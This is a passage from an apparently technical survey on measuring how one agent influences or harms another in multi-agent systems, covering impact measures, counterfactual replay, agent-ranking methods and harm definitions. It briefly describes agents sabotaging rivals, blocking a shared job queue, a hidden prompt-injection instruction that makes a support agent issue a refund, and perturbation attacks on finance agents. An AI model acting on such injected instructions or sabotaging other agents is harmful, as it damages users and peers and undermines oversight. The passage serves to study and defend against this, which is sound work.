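This criterion gives the right answer in both cases where pairwise mutual information is misleading. If an import fails whenever two agents pick different data formats, switching one agent's format while holding the other's fixed changes the importing agent's return. If A and B both copy a random feed, changing A's output while holding the feed fixed doesn't change B's return.

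To apply the criterion, an investigator needs to know which actions came with which rewards. A record of rewards alone isn't enough, as *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves with two systems in which two agents each flip a fair coin. The first agent's coin sets the reward in one system, and the second agent's coin sets it in the other. Both systems have the same policies and the same distribution of rewards, but the first agent affects the reward in only one of them.

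### The total and state impact measurements

Complete independence is rare, so Pieroth and colleagues also measure how strong a dependence is. Their basic quantity is the impact sample,

U_i→j(s, a) = max Q_j(s, a_−i, a_i) − min Q_j(s, a_−i, a_i),

where the maximum and minimum are over all the actions i could take, while the other agents' actions stay as they were.

In the stock network, let C earn 1 if its order succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let the agents take turns. C's expected reward is 0.91 when A writes the right figure and 0.27 when A writes a wrong one, so A's impact sample on C is 0.64. This equals the total effect from the first section, because B and C respond normally after A's action. B's impact sample depends on what A wrote. If the figure is right, C's expected reward is 0.95 after a right summary and 0.55 after a wrong one, so B's impact sample is 0.40. If the figure is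 wrong, those expected rewards are 0.75 and 0.15, so B's impact sample is 0.60.

The state impact measurement (SIM) averages the impact sample over the actions that agents normally take in one particular state. The total impact measurement (TIM) also averages over states:

TI_i→j = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(s, a) U_i→j(s, a),

where d(s) is the share of time the system spends in state s and π(s, a) is the probability of the combined actions a in that state. If A is wrong in 5% of runs, B's impact sample at its own turn averages 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.41. But TIM also counts the turns in which B can do nothing. With three turns per order, B's TIM is about 0.14 and A's is about 0.21. Adding idle steps would lower both values without making either agent any less dangerous. The state version doesn't have this problem, so it is probably more useful for systems in which agents spend much of their time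 waiting.

To estimate TIM, an observer keeps a running average:

ν_t+1 = (1 − α_t) ν_t + α_t U_i→j(s_t, a_t; η_t).

Here ν is the current estimate of TIM, α_t is a step size, and η_t denotes the parameters of a model of Q_j that is being learned at the same time. After each step, the observer uses this model to estimate what j's return would have been under each of i's possible actions, subtracts the smallest estimate from the largest, and updates the running average ν with the difference. Agent i does not have to take the alternative actions at that moment.

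Pieroth and colleagues prove that the average converges under certain conditions. The step sizes must shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. The model of Q must change continuously with its parameters, which must stay bounded and converge. Every agent must have a nonzero chance of taking each action in each state, and the system must be able to get from any state to any other without falling into a fixed cycle.

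These last two conditions are hard to meet in a study of harm. An agent that has never sabotaged anyone provides no data on what its sabotage would do. And if an agent permanently deletes the only copy of a file, the system can't return to its earlier state, so the proof doesn't cover some of the worst cases. An investigator could reset the system after each episode, but would then be measuring a system in which all damage is temporary.

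Convergence also doesn't make the result correct, since the average settles on whatever the final model of Q implies. The error is at most twice the largest error in Q:

|TI_i→j − estimated TI_i→j| ≤ 2 max |Q_j − estimated Q_j|.

The factor of two arises because the maximum and the minimum can be wrong in opposite directions. If the model estimates C's return as 0.96 instead of 0.91 after a right figure, and as 0.22 instead of 0.27 after a wrong one, A's impact sample is 0.74 instead of 0.64.

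For independent agents, errors in Q can only raise the estimate, because the true impact sample is zero and any difference between the model's errors for two actions produces a positive value. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected gap between the largest and smallest is about 0.11 with two actions, 0.31 with ten and 0.50 with a hundred. An investigator therefore needs a threshold for deciding that an estimate reflects real impact, and the threshold should rise with the number of actions.

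### Tests in a random environment and a coin game

Pieroth and colleagues first tested the method in a small environment with five agents, five states, two actions per agent and random rewards. They made some agents independent of others and calculated the correct values directly. Over 50 repetitions, the estimates steadily approached those values. The final errors were larger when fewer agents depended on one another, as expected from the upward bias.

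In these runs, the researchers stopped the agents' actions from affecting the next state, so the runs tested only influence on immediate reward. In a further test, they kept all dependencies and let the policies change during measurement. The errors still fell, but more slowly.

The second environment was a game in which three agents collected coins on a 10 × 10 grid. Each agent had its own type of coin but earned 1 for any coin it picked up. If agent 1 took a coin that belonged to agent 2 or 3, the owner lost 2. Agent 3 also lost 2 when agent 2 took one of its coins. No other pickup caused a penalty. The agents learned to pick up every coin they could.

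The estimated TIM matched these rules. Agent 1 had a large impact on every agent, agent 2 on itself and agent 3, and agent 3 mainly on itself. The SIM estimates were also plausible. Agent 1's estimated impact on agent 2 was high when agent 1 stood beside one of agent 2's coins, and much lower when it stood beside one of its own. But the SIM estimates varied so much that the researchers only compared them between positions, rather than interpreting their absolute size.

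The coin game is good evidence that the method can recover a simple pattern without knowing the rules. It is weaker evidence of the method's accuracy, because nobody knew the correct values. The researchers also ran 10,000 copies of the game in parallel, which takes little compute on a small grid but would take a great deal with agents that each work for hours.

### Capacity to harm and harm done

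Suppose that agent i can raise j's return by 10, leave j alone, or lower j's return by 6. The impact sample is 10 − (−6) = 16, whichever action i takes. But the harm, compared with leaving j alone, is 6 if i lowers j's return and zero if i leaves j alone.

The measure is unsigned, so it can't distinguish an agent that can only help from one that can only harm. An agent that can add 10 to another's expected return or do nothing scores 10, and so does an agent that can subtract 10 or do nothing. Like Seitzer and colleagues' measure, it measures what an agent could do, whether or not the agent does it.

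This measure can underestimate as well as overestimate i's capacity to affect j's return. It can be too low because Q covers only one changed action, after which i returns to its normal policy. One extra request to a crowded job queue may delay another agent by almost nothing, and so have a tiny impact sample, but millions of requests can block the queue completely. A value of zero is more reliable than a small one, because if no single action of i changes j's Q in any state, no sequence of such actions can change j's return either, as long as the other agents keep to their policies.

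Wang and colleagues keep the sign. Their Value of Interaction is the expected difference between an agent's Q and what its Q would be if one averaged over the other agent's usual states and actions. They rewrite it as

VoI_i→j = E[ r_j(s, a) − r_j(s_j, a_j) + γ (1 − p(s′_j | s_j, a_j) / p(s′_j | s, a)) V_j(s′) ].

The first difference is i's effect on j's immediate reward, which includes a curiosity bonus. The term in brackets is i's effect on the probability of j's next state s′_j. V_j is j's expected return from that state, and γ discounts later rewards.

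This comparison makes i's usual behaviour the baseline, which causes trouble for harm. The table applies it to the example, on the assumption that i affects only j's immediate reward:

| i's usual behaviour | j's average return | Impact sample | Sabotage compared with i's usual behaviour | Sabotage compared with leaving j alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaves j alone 90% of the time, sabotages 10% | −0.6 | 16 | −5.4 | −6 |
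| helps half the time, sabotages half | 2 | 16 | −8 | −6 |
| always sabotages | −6 | 16 | 0 | −6 |

An agent that always sabotages scores zero because the score compares its actions with its own usual behavior. The average over all of i's actions is also zero in every row, since deviations from an average cancel out. Wang and colleagues state that VoI is zero only if j's rewards and transitions don't depend on i, but this example contradicts that. An investigator would have to look at individual steps, and even then would learn only whether i behaved worse than usual.

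Other researchers use different baselines. *PIMAEX* (2025) compares the value an agent expects with and without information from a peer. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the Clarke pivot charge, an idea from economics, to cases where agents compete to be selected. The charge for agent i is how well the other agents could do if i were absent and the system made the best choice without it, minus how well they do now. An agent that displaced work worth 6 to its peers, with no benefit to them, would be charged 6. The calculation relies on reported values, so it needs a way to make agents report them honestly.

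Fayad and Ibrahim (2021), in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, measure something further from harm. They estimate what a teammate's Q would become if the influencing agent kept repeating one action, then take the squared gap between this estimate and a target made up of the teammate's reward and its predicted later return. They treat a smaller gap as better influence, but a small gap mainly means that the teammate's return is predictable. If another agent consistently sabotaged the teammate, and the teammate's Q correctly predicted this, the gap would be almost zero.

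Their agents reached the target room in 68% of attempts in a version of the three-door maze. Agents trained with Wang and colleagues' return-based bonus reached it in 34%, and those trained with the mutual-information bonus in 46%, although Wang and colleagues had found the return-based bonus better in their own version. These figures measure how well each bonus helps agents learn, and a bonus can help without measuring influence accurately.

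### When a map of dependence is useful

Pieroth and colleagues could reply that none of this counts against their measure, because they designed it to map dependence. They require only that the value be positive when j's return depends on i's actions and zero when it doesn't, and they say that no single quantity can express influence for every purpose. That reply is fair, but it would be a mistake to use the measure to decide which agents are to blame.

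Before anything goes wrong, a monitor can use such a map to see which agents most need tighter permissions or closer logging, and the state version to see when to watch them. After an incident, a reliable zero would rule out an agent as a cause, and large values would suggest which agents to test first. TIM and SIM also change continuously as policies change, so a slight adjustment to an agent shouldn't make the map useless, though replacing the agent's model may be a much larger change.

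A good model of Q also makes it easy to tell whether i's influence helps or harms j. In the example, an investigator could report that i can raise j's expected return by 10 or lower it by 6, instead of reporting only the total of 16. With a record of what i actually did, the same model gives an estimate of the harm done. Both require deciding which action counts as leaving j alone, and sometimes none does, as with Agent A, which has to write some figure.

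It is harder to tell from Q how the effect reached j, because Q combines effects on reward with effects through the shared state. Suppose one agent immediately takes something worth 6 from j, and another locks j's account, which reduces j's reward by 2 in each of the next three steps. Q falls by 6 in both cases, but in the second case a monitor could restore the account before most of the loss occurs. Wang and colleagues' formula at least has separate terms for reward and transitions.

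Looking only at immediate rewards would be worse. *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when agents affect only their neighbours in a network, influence travels at most one link per step, so damage from a distant agent can't appear in j's reward straight away.

*A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) describes how the rest of a system affects one agent's local problem in enough detail to predict that agent's observations and rewards exactly. In the paper's example, a waiter may need to know when the food will be ready but not how the cook prepares it. Such a description would be more useful to an investigator than a single influence score, but it requires a model of the whole system, which is rarely available for agents that write code and send messages.

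### Language-model agents

Most return-based work on language-model agents is about training teams, not detecting harm within them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, includes only one method that estimates the value of individual messages by trying alternatives. That method, C3, uses a reward that the whole team shares.

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes C3, which returns to the point where an agent wrote a message, draws several alternative messages from the same agent, and lets the rest of the team finish the task with each one. The average final reward across the runs that use a message estimates Q for that message. The message's credit is this estimate minus the average estimate for the other alternatives. As with the Value of Interaction, an agent that would have written something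 equally harmful every time gets a score near zero.

In a team of two agents built on a small model, Qwen3-4B, C3 ranked the alternatives fairly well. With four continuations per message, its rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with those from a separate set of 16 continuations. A neural network that learned to predict Q from the same runs reached only 0.29. TIM also depends on a learned model of Q, so success in the coin game may not carry over to text. However, this result comes from one small team, and better predictors may do better elsewhere.

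Text also makes the maximum and minimum hard to define. An agent in the coin game had five actions, while a language model could write a practically unlimited number of messages. The most damaging message may be one it would almost never write, so a sample of ordinary messages could badly understate its capacity. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) adds that a message's effect can depend heavily on context, and that naively trying out alternatives takes too much computation for long outputs.

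A shared reward hides harm between teammates. If A wastes an hour of C's time but the team still finishes, A's messages may get full credit. *IF-MAP* (2026) has the same limitation for detecting this harm, because it changes one agent's prompt and measures the effect on the whole workflow's error. That could show that A affects the workflow without showing that C was harmed.

Games with separate payoffs avoid this problem. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), researchers trained one language-model agent to influence how another learned. The trained agent could harm the other by exploiting it in competitive games, and help it by steering it towards mutual benefit in cooperative ones. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a training method that accounts for how an agent's actions relate to its opponent's returns. These results suggest that return-based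 measures can work for language models when the rules determine how well each agent did.

### Agents without a defined reward

Agents at work usually have instructions but no scoring rules. In the migration experiment, for example, nobody specified what an hour's delay or a lost account was worth. To calculate Q, an investigator has to choose a score, and different scores can lead to different conclusions. An agent that lost ten hours to sabotage but still finished the migration suffered no harm if the score is whether the migration succeeded, but a lot if the score is time.

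Multiplying C's score by ten multiplies every agent's impact on C by ten. This doesn't change the ranking of agents by their impact on C, but it can change whether A appears to affect C more than it affects B. Comparing A's impact on different agents therefore makes sense only if their scores share a common scale.

One could instead try to infer what an agent values from its choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with games about money and the environment. The method has to assume a form for the agent's preferences, in this case a weighting of its own payoff, its partner's payoff, the gap between the two, and the environmental outcome. If an agent cared about something else, such as finishing quickly, the method would attribute its choices to the wrong motives.

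The certainty measure that Selmonaj and colleagues propose needs no rewards, but it can't reliably tell help from harm. For functional harm, a score based on the task the user assigned is usually better than either of these substitutes. The score should also cover the files, access and time that the agent will need for later tasks; otherwise, sabotage that takes effect after the current task ends will count as harmless.

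## Changing one agent and running the system again

A model of expected return predicts how C would fare if A acted differently. In a replay, someone tests that prediction by changing what A did, running the system again, and seeing what happens to C.

The main argument for replay is that a log records only one version of events, and systems that work differently can leave similar logs. Flipping A's output and rerunning the system shows whether A influences the other agent in the two cases that mislead pairwise mutual information. If A and B copy the same feed, B's output doesn't change. In the other case, C computes an exclusive-or with A's output as one of the inputs, so flipping A's output changes C's.

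Intervention also controls for common causes, such as the faulty supplier feed that both corrupts A's figure and blocks C's orders. Once the investigator sets A's figure, the feed can't create a difference between runs with the right figure and runs with the wrong one.

This argument assumes that the rerun differs from the original only in the way the investigator intended. This is hard to ensure with language-model agents, and the methods below differ mainly in how they address this difficulty.

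### The procedure

The investigator first records a run, including its prompts, messages, tool results and the state of shared files, in enough detail to restore the system at any step. They then return to the step where the suspect agent acted, change its output, and let every later agent respond to the new version. Because language models' outputs are partly random, the investigator reruns the system from that step many times, both with and without the change. The difference in average outcome between the two groups of runs estimates the effect of the change.

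The investigator can set the output to a chosen value, remove it, or resample it by having the same agent answer the same prompt again. C3, the method that scores messages by trying alternatives, uses resampling. The choice greatly affects the result. In the stock network, setting A's figure to a wrong value instead of the right one raises C's failure rate by 0.64. If A's figure was right and the investigator resamples it, C's failure rate rises by 0.032, from 0.09 to 0.122, because A errs only 5% of the time. Both numbers are correct, but the first measures the damage an error does, while the second also reflects how rarely A makes one.

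### How many runs it takes

Suppose an investigator doesn't know the stock network's probabilities and runs it 50 times with a wrong figure and 50 times with the right one. The standard error of the difference in failure rates is

√(0.73 × 0.27 / 50 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 50) ≈ 0.075,

so the investigator can expect a result of about 0.64 ± 0.15 with 95% confidence. That is easily enough to establish that A's errors harm C.

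Smaller effects are much more expensive to find. Suppose another agent raises C's failure rate from 0.09 to 0.14. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 × 0.91 + 0.14 × 0.86) / 0.05² ≈ 634

runs, or about 630. With only 50 runs per arm, the chance of detecting it is about 12%, so a null result from a small replay study is weak evidence that an agent is harmless.

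Testing ten agents this way, with one shared set of unchanged runs, takes about 7,000 runs. If each run lasts a minute, doing them one after another takes about five days. If each lasts four hours, as in Anthropic's migration experiment, the test takes more than three years unless many runs go in parallel. Replay therefore works well for finding large effects in short tasks but is poorly suited to ruling out small effects in long ones.

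### Ranking agents by altered outputs

*CAIR* (Counterfactual-based Agent Influence Ranker; Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) ranks the agents in a workflow by how much each affects the final output. It runs the workflow on a typical request and records each agent's output. For each agent in turn, a language model writes a replacement output that is as different as possible from the original but still a valid response to the agent's input. The remaining agents continue from the replacement.

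The method scores the result as

influence = 0.6 × (F − rD) + 0.4 × W.

F is how much the final output changed, measured by the distance between numerical representations of the two versions. D is how much the agent's own output changed. W counts changes to the set of agents that ran and to their order. The factor r is the share of agent calls still to finish, including the altered one, so in a chain of four agents it is 1 if the first is altered and ¼ if the last is.

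Subtracting rD corrects for the size of the alteration and for how much of the workflow it could affect. This correction seems wrong for detecting harm. Suppose an alteration of 0.5 changes the final output by 0.5 and doesn't change the order of agents. The altered agent scores 0 if it was first in the chain and 0.225 if it was last. An early error that passes undiminished through every later agent therefore looks harmless, although an investigator would particularly want to find it.

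Giloni and colleagues tested the method on 30 software-generated workflows, with 230 tasks such as suggesting gifts and planning trips. In ten workflows the agents worked in sequence, in ten a central agent (the orchestrator) chose which agent acted next, and in ten a router sent each request down one of three branches. Nobody knew the true rankings, so the researchers built a substitute. They recorded 150 runs of each task, trained a statistical model to predict the final output from what each agent had added, and used a standard technique called SHAP to estimate which agents the model relied on.

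This table gives the percentage of cases in which each method agreed with the substitute, first on the most influential agent and then on the whole ranking:

| Type of workflow | CAIR | Eigenvector centrality | Betweenness centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 35 / 24 | 48 / 26 | 29 / 18 |
| Orchestrator | 100 / 24 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Router | 93 / 40 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Overall | 76 / 29 | 49 / 9 | 43 / 6 |

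CAIR did better overall, but eigenvector centrality beat it on both of these measures in sequential workflows. The perfect scores for orchestrators mean little, because every message passes through the orchestrator and all three methods ranked it first.

Judging an intervention by its agreement with a model trained on passive records is also odd, because if the case for intervention is right, some of the disagreements may come from the model's errors. People mostly preferred CAIR's rankings when Giloni and colleagues asked them to choose between conflicting ones. That is mildly encouraging, but people's impressions of which agent matters aren't measurements either.

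CAIR limits computation by making only one altered run for each agent call. Analysing a workflow with J calls still takes about J(J + 1)/2 calls, because a change near the start requires rerunning nearly the whole workflow. The longest analysis in the tests covered 13 calls and took 24 minutes. Giloni and colleagues estimate that analysing 15 requests with 70 calls each would take about a week. A single altered run can't separate the effect of the alteration from ordinary variation between runs, and repeating each one 50 times would increase the estimated time from a week to nearly a year.

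The score doesn't distinguish better final answers from worse ones, so it measures influence, not harm. It can still help in deciding where to put safeguards. When only the top-ranked half of the agents had filters for toxic text, responses took 28% less time than when every agent had them, and the rate of non-toxic outputs was about 5% lower.

### When every later step runs again

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund does the damage, but the agent had already committed to it one step earlier. To find that step, the method goes through the steps in turn, keeping everything before each one fixed, resampling the step, and running everything after it again. It then estimates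 how often the bad outcome still occurs. The method applies equally well when different agents take the steps.

The difficulty is that resampling an early step also gives every later agent a fresh chance to act differently. Suppose an agent D joins the stock network and starts each run by writing a greeting that nobody reads. In one recorded run, A's figure and B's summary were both wrong and C's order failed. If each agent in turn acts again, and so do all the agents after it, the failure rates are:

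| Agent that acts again first | C's failure rate in the reruns |
|---|---|
| D | 0.12 |
| A | 0.12 |
| B | 0.73 |
| C | 0.85 |

The greeting has no effect. The failure rate falls only because A acts again after D and usually gets the figure right, which makes D appear to matter as much as A.

Shah deals with this by looking for a "point of commitment", the latest step whose resampling still makes a statistically significant difference. This rule correctly identified the middle step in an artificial three-step system where that step determined the outcome. Shah argues that any attribution method needs tests like this one, with a known answer, and the software includes them. It can also use Shapley values to estimate how responsibility divides between steps that cause a failure only when combined.

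The rule is less reliable when the last agent behaves somewhat randomly. In the stock network, ten reruns per agent would usually be too few to establish an effect for B or C, so the rule would most often select A. With 50 reruns per agent, it would usually select C, because C's order would succeed in about 15% of reruns even with both inputs wrong. More data would therefore shift the blame from A, which made the original error, to C, which A misled. The rule identifies the last point where the run might have gone better, which is useful for deciding where to add a check, but it is often unreliable for determining which agent harmed another.

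### Reusing the same random draws

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) reuses the random draws from the original run so that later agents' choices don't change by chance alone. If D's greeting changes but A makes its choice with the same draw, A writes the same wrong figure and C fails again, so D's measured effect is exactly zero.

Mahale demonstrates this with an artificial four-step chain. One step retrieves a value of 0 or 1 with equal probability. A later step, the action, copies that value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the retrieved value and the action, and the other two steps do nothing. With fresh draws, the useless first step and the retrieval have the same measured effect in every possible run. In a run where the retrieved value and the action were both 1, both effects are −0.50. With reused draws, the retrieval's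 effect is still −0.50, but the useless step's effect is zero.

However, a measured effect of zero doesn't mean that a step did nothing. In about one run in ten, the later step reverses the retrieved value. If the retrieval then changes from 1 to 0, the action changes from 0 to 1, and the average stays at 0.5. The retrieval affects the outcome in two ways that cancel out, so its measured effect is zero. An investigator with only one recorded run should be reluctant to clear an agent because its measured effect is zero.

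Mahale also applied Shah's rule to 60 recorded runs of the chain. The rule picked the step that carried out the action every time, while the effect with reused draws was largest for the retrieval in 52 of the 60. Mahale doesn't conclude that Shah's rule is wrong, because the rule identifies where the outcome became fixed, while the effect with reused draws measures whose choice made the difference. The latter is usually closer to what people mean when they ask which agent did the harm.

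Reusing draws can also save a lot of computing. In the earlier example, where an agent raises C's failure rate from 0.09 to 0.14, the investigator needed about 630 runs per arm. In the best case, where every order that failed without the change also fails with it, about 150 pairs of runs would be enough.

They don't work perfectly with language models. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The sampler lines these probabilities up between 0 and 1, draws a random number, and picks the token whose interval contains it. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the original run, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 after the investigator changes an earlier message. The intervals are then:

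| Token | Original run | Changed run | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.2 |

The same random number picks the same token in both runs with probability 0.8. A better technique, maximal coupling, uses both sets of probabilities to make the two choices agree as often as possible. Its probability of agreement is

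1 − ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|,

where p_i and q_i are the probabilities of token i in the two runs. Here that is 0.9.

The gap between the techniques grows with the size of the vocabulary. In Mahale's simulations, with maximal coupling, both runs chose the same token 82% of the time at one level of difference between the runs, whatever the vocabulary size. With the random number reused, they matched up to 63% of the time for a vocabulary of 32 tokens, but as little as 0.4% of the time for 100,000. Maximal coupling requires the model's original probabilities, which ordinary logs rarely contain.

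Even maximal coupling can't reliably keep long messages identical. With 99% agreement on each token, a 200-token message would stay the same only about 13% of the time. This may matter less than it seems, because two messages can differ in wording and still lead the next agent to the same decision. There is no direct evidence for this, since Mahale tested the techniques only on artificial probabilities because the live system needed for the planned experiment wasn't available.

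A model can respond differently to the same prompt even with the sampler's randomness switched off. Mahale cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times under this setting and got 80 different responses, all identical for the first 102 tokens. The responses varied because the server groups requests together, and the size of the group slightly changes the arithmetic. Software that removes this dependence made all 1,000 responses identical. Few investigators can choose how a commercial provider runs its servers, but Shah found that a model on a local machine, handling one request at a time with a fixed random seed, reproduced its output exactly.

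The best safeguard is a null replay, in which the investigator reruns the system without changing anything and measures how much the result differs from the original run. Mahale proposes that nobody should report an effect smaller than this difference.

### Seven finance agents and a measure of amplification

*HARP* (Harm Amplification through Role Perturbation; Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) uses paired runs to measure how far harm spreads from one agent to others. Its test system handles requests such as bank transfers and portfolio reviews. A router calls the specialists it needs from a set of seven agents, which cover policy, customer service, risk, compliance, fraud, financial analysis and portfolios. A decision engine approves or rejects the request.

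For each request, the researchers reset a simulated database, ran the system normally, reset the database again, and ran the system with a perturbation. They compared each agent's outputs in the two runs. A rule-based score counted differences in numbers, wording, the people or accounts named, whether the agent approved or rejected the request, and whether something blocked it. Two AI judges also scored the difference. An agent's harm score H(a) is the average of the three scores, and

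local harm = Σ H(a) over the agents that the attack targeted,

global harm = Σ H(a) over all agents that took part,

amplification = global harm / local harm.

The perturbations fell into four regimes. In the first, one agent gave altered information. In the second, several agents gave altered information that fitted together. In the third, the agents worked normally but from misleading shared context. In the fourth, the alteration was delayed or persisted in memory. Each regime had three scenarios. The averages without any defence were:

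| What was altered | Attack success | Local harm | Global harm | Amplification | Impact, clean run | Impact, perturbed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 58% | 0.22 | 0.87 | 3.91 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Several agents | 69% | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.47 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Shared context | 71% | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.64 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Delayed or persistent | 60% | 0.78 | 1.12 | 1.49 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

An attack counted as successful if the alteration took effect, the system completed the task, and nothing blocked the response. A separate impact score, from 0 to 1, measured how badly the whole run went, based on criteria such as whether the system used the right accounts, followed its own evidence, and told the customer the truth.

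Attacks succeeded most often with misleading shared context, but the lead over the second regime was only three attacks out of 150. Average impact was clearly highest in the fourth regime. That average probably comes from about 50 attacks, because the delayed alteration took effect only on every third request.

The researchers also tested four defences. The most effective, IntegrityGuard, compares each agent's finished output with its task and its tool records, and blocks the output if they conflict. It reduced attack success to between 5% and 25%, but only 60% to 88% of legitimate requests went through properly.

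All seven agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Current models may be better at detecting when another agent's report doesn't fit the evidence, so these effects would probably differ in size if the agents ran on current models.

### What the amplification ratio measures

Rahman and colleagues conclude from their ratio that altering a single specialist causes the strongest amplification, but the ratio depends heavily on how many agents the attack targets. If six agents take part and all deviate equally from the clean run, the ratio is 6 when the attack targets one of them and 2 when it targets three, although the system's behaviour is the same. They recognise that targeting several agents raises local harm from the start. This makes the 3.91 and the 1.47 hard to compare.

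The ratio also can't fall below 1, because global harm includes local harm, so it can't show when the other agents correct the original error. One published value, 0.993 in the fourth regime, is below this limit, most likely because of a small inconsistency in scoring or averaging the runs.

A defence can lower amplification, the ratio of global to local harm, without reducing global harm. In the first scenario of the first regime, where the altered agent was the financial analyst, IntegrityGuard cut amplification from 3.44 to 1.52, but global harm stayed at 0.55. The ratio fell because measured local harm rose from 0.16 to 0.36. The blocking itself probably caused this rise, since a message that blocks the analyst's output differs more from the clean output than a subtly altered number does, and the measure counts that difference as harm. The defence did reduce attack success, from 44% to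 6%.

A more basic problem is that deviation from a clean run isn't the same as harm. A fraud agent that notices an altered account and rejects the transfer deviates by doing its job, and an agent that phrases the same conclusion differently also deviates. Impact is much closer to harm. Subtracting the clean runs' impact from the perturbed runs' impact leaves 0.12, 0.26, 0.28 and 0.45 in the four regimes, and the regime with by far the most amplification has the lowest figure.

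Some of the deviation may not be due to the attack. Rahman and colleagues don't report how much two clean runs of the same request differ, but one of their scenarios provides a rough substitute. In that scenario, they altered only the customer service agent, which carries out a transfer after the other specialists have reported and the decision engine has approved it. Nothing customer service does at that point should change the earlier reports. Yet local harm was 0.27 and global harm was 0.98, so the other agents contributed 0.71, and amplification was 3.66.

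If the agents ran in the prescribed order, that 0.71 must come from ordinary variation between runs or from the scoring. Subtracting it would reduce amplification to 1, meaning that the harm didn't spread. In another scenario, the altered agent assessed risk, so later agents could see its report. There the other agents contributed 0.85, not much more than 0.71. The requests differed between scenarios, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it is a good reason not to read the 3.91 as evidence that harm nearly quadrupled as it spread. Running each request twice without a perturbation would have shown how much deviation occurs without one.

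### Actions that can't be repeated and changes that aren't realistic

Many agents send emails, move money or delete files, and an investigator can't safely repeat such actions hundreds of times. Shah uses only simulated tools, and HARP uses a simulated bank. Mahale proposes that developers label each tool by whether its effects are harmless, repeatable or reversible. Replay software would then block dangerous tools and record each blocked call, so readers know which cases the results leave out. Mahale also proposes storing the outside information that agents read during the original run, such as a price or an account balance, because otherwise the rerun may differ for reasons unrelated to the change.

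Stored responses can hide the harm that agents cause one another through shared resources. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents blocked the queue with automatic requests. Suppose an investigator removes one agent and replays the rest with the queue's original responses. The queue will still turn away the same requests, so the removed agent will appear to have had no effect. The simulation has to include a queue that responds to the number of requests it receives. The investigator can use stored responses for things the agents don't affect, but needs a working model of anything through which they might affect each other.

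The change also needs to be realistic. Mahale avoids removing steps because that puts the system in a situation it would not normally face. If A's file is missing, C may stop and ask for help, so the test would show little about how C responds to a wrong figure. Removing a whole agent can be more natural. For example, running the migration experiment with two copies of Claude instead of three would create an ordinary situation with one fewer rival. CAIR's replacements are valid outputs but deliberately extreme, so they may overstate the influence of an agent whose output normally varies little.

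Resampling keeps the change realistic because the agent itself produces the alternative. But, as with C3, an agent that gives the same harmful answer every time has a measured effect of zero. The investigator should therefore record how often resampling changed the action, and set the action directly if it rarely changed.

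## What turns influence into harm

A replay can show that C's order fails more often when A's figure is wrong. To call that difference harm, an investigator must also choose a baseline for C's result and a scale for ranking results, and either choice can reverse the conclusion.

In the stock network, suppose C scores 1 for a successful order and 0 for anything else. C succeeds 91% of the time with a right figure from A and 27% of the time with a wrong one. If the baseline is a right figure, the wrong figure harms C by lowering its average score by 0.64. If the baseline is that A writes nothing, C places no order and scores 0, so the wrong figure benefits C by 0.27. Now suppose a failed order loses money and scores −1. C's average score with a wrong figure is then 0.27 − 0.73 = −0.46, which is worse than the 0 it gets for placing no order, so the wrong figure harms C on either baseline.

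Researchers developed the most precise definitions of harm with people in mind, particularly patients. Two of these definitions use a causal model, a set of equations that determines each variable from its causes. The model lets researchers calculate what would have happened if somebody had acted differently.

### Harm compared with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a widely accepted view in philosophy, that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. To make "without it" precise, they compare the action with a default action ā, which the investigator chooses. If an agent took action a in context x and the outcome was y, the harm is

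h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}.

The sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default action could have produced. P is the probability that the default would have produced y*, given what actually happened, and U measures how good each outcome is for the victim. The maximum keeps only the cases in which the victim would have done better under the default. Benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in average utility between the action taken and the default.

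Two actions can therefore be equally good on average and still do different amounts of harm. Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. But half of the patients Treatment 2 kills, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it, whereas Treatment 1 kills no one. If the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2.

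This also means average failure rates don't determine the amount of harm. In the stock network, C fails in 73% of runs with a wrong figure and 9% with a right one. If a wrong figure never rescues an order that would otherwise have failed, its expected harm is 0.64 and its expected benefit is 0. If it rescues as many as possible, the harm is 0.73 and the benefit is 0.09. Replays with fresh random draws can't distinguish these possibilities. Replays that reuse the original draws give a single answer, but that answer depends on how the software matches the draws between the two runs.

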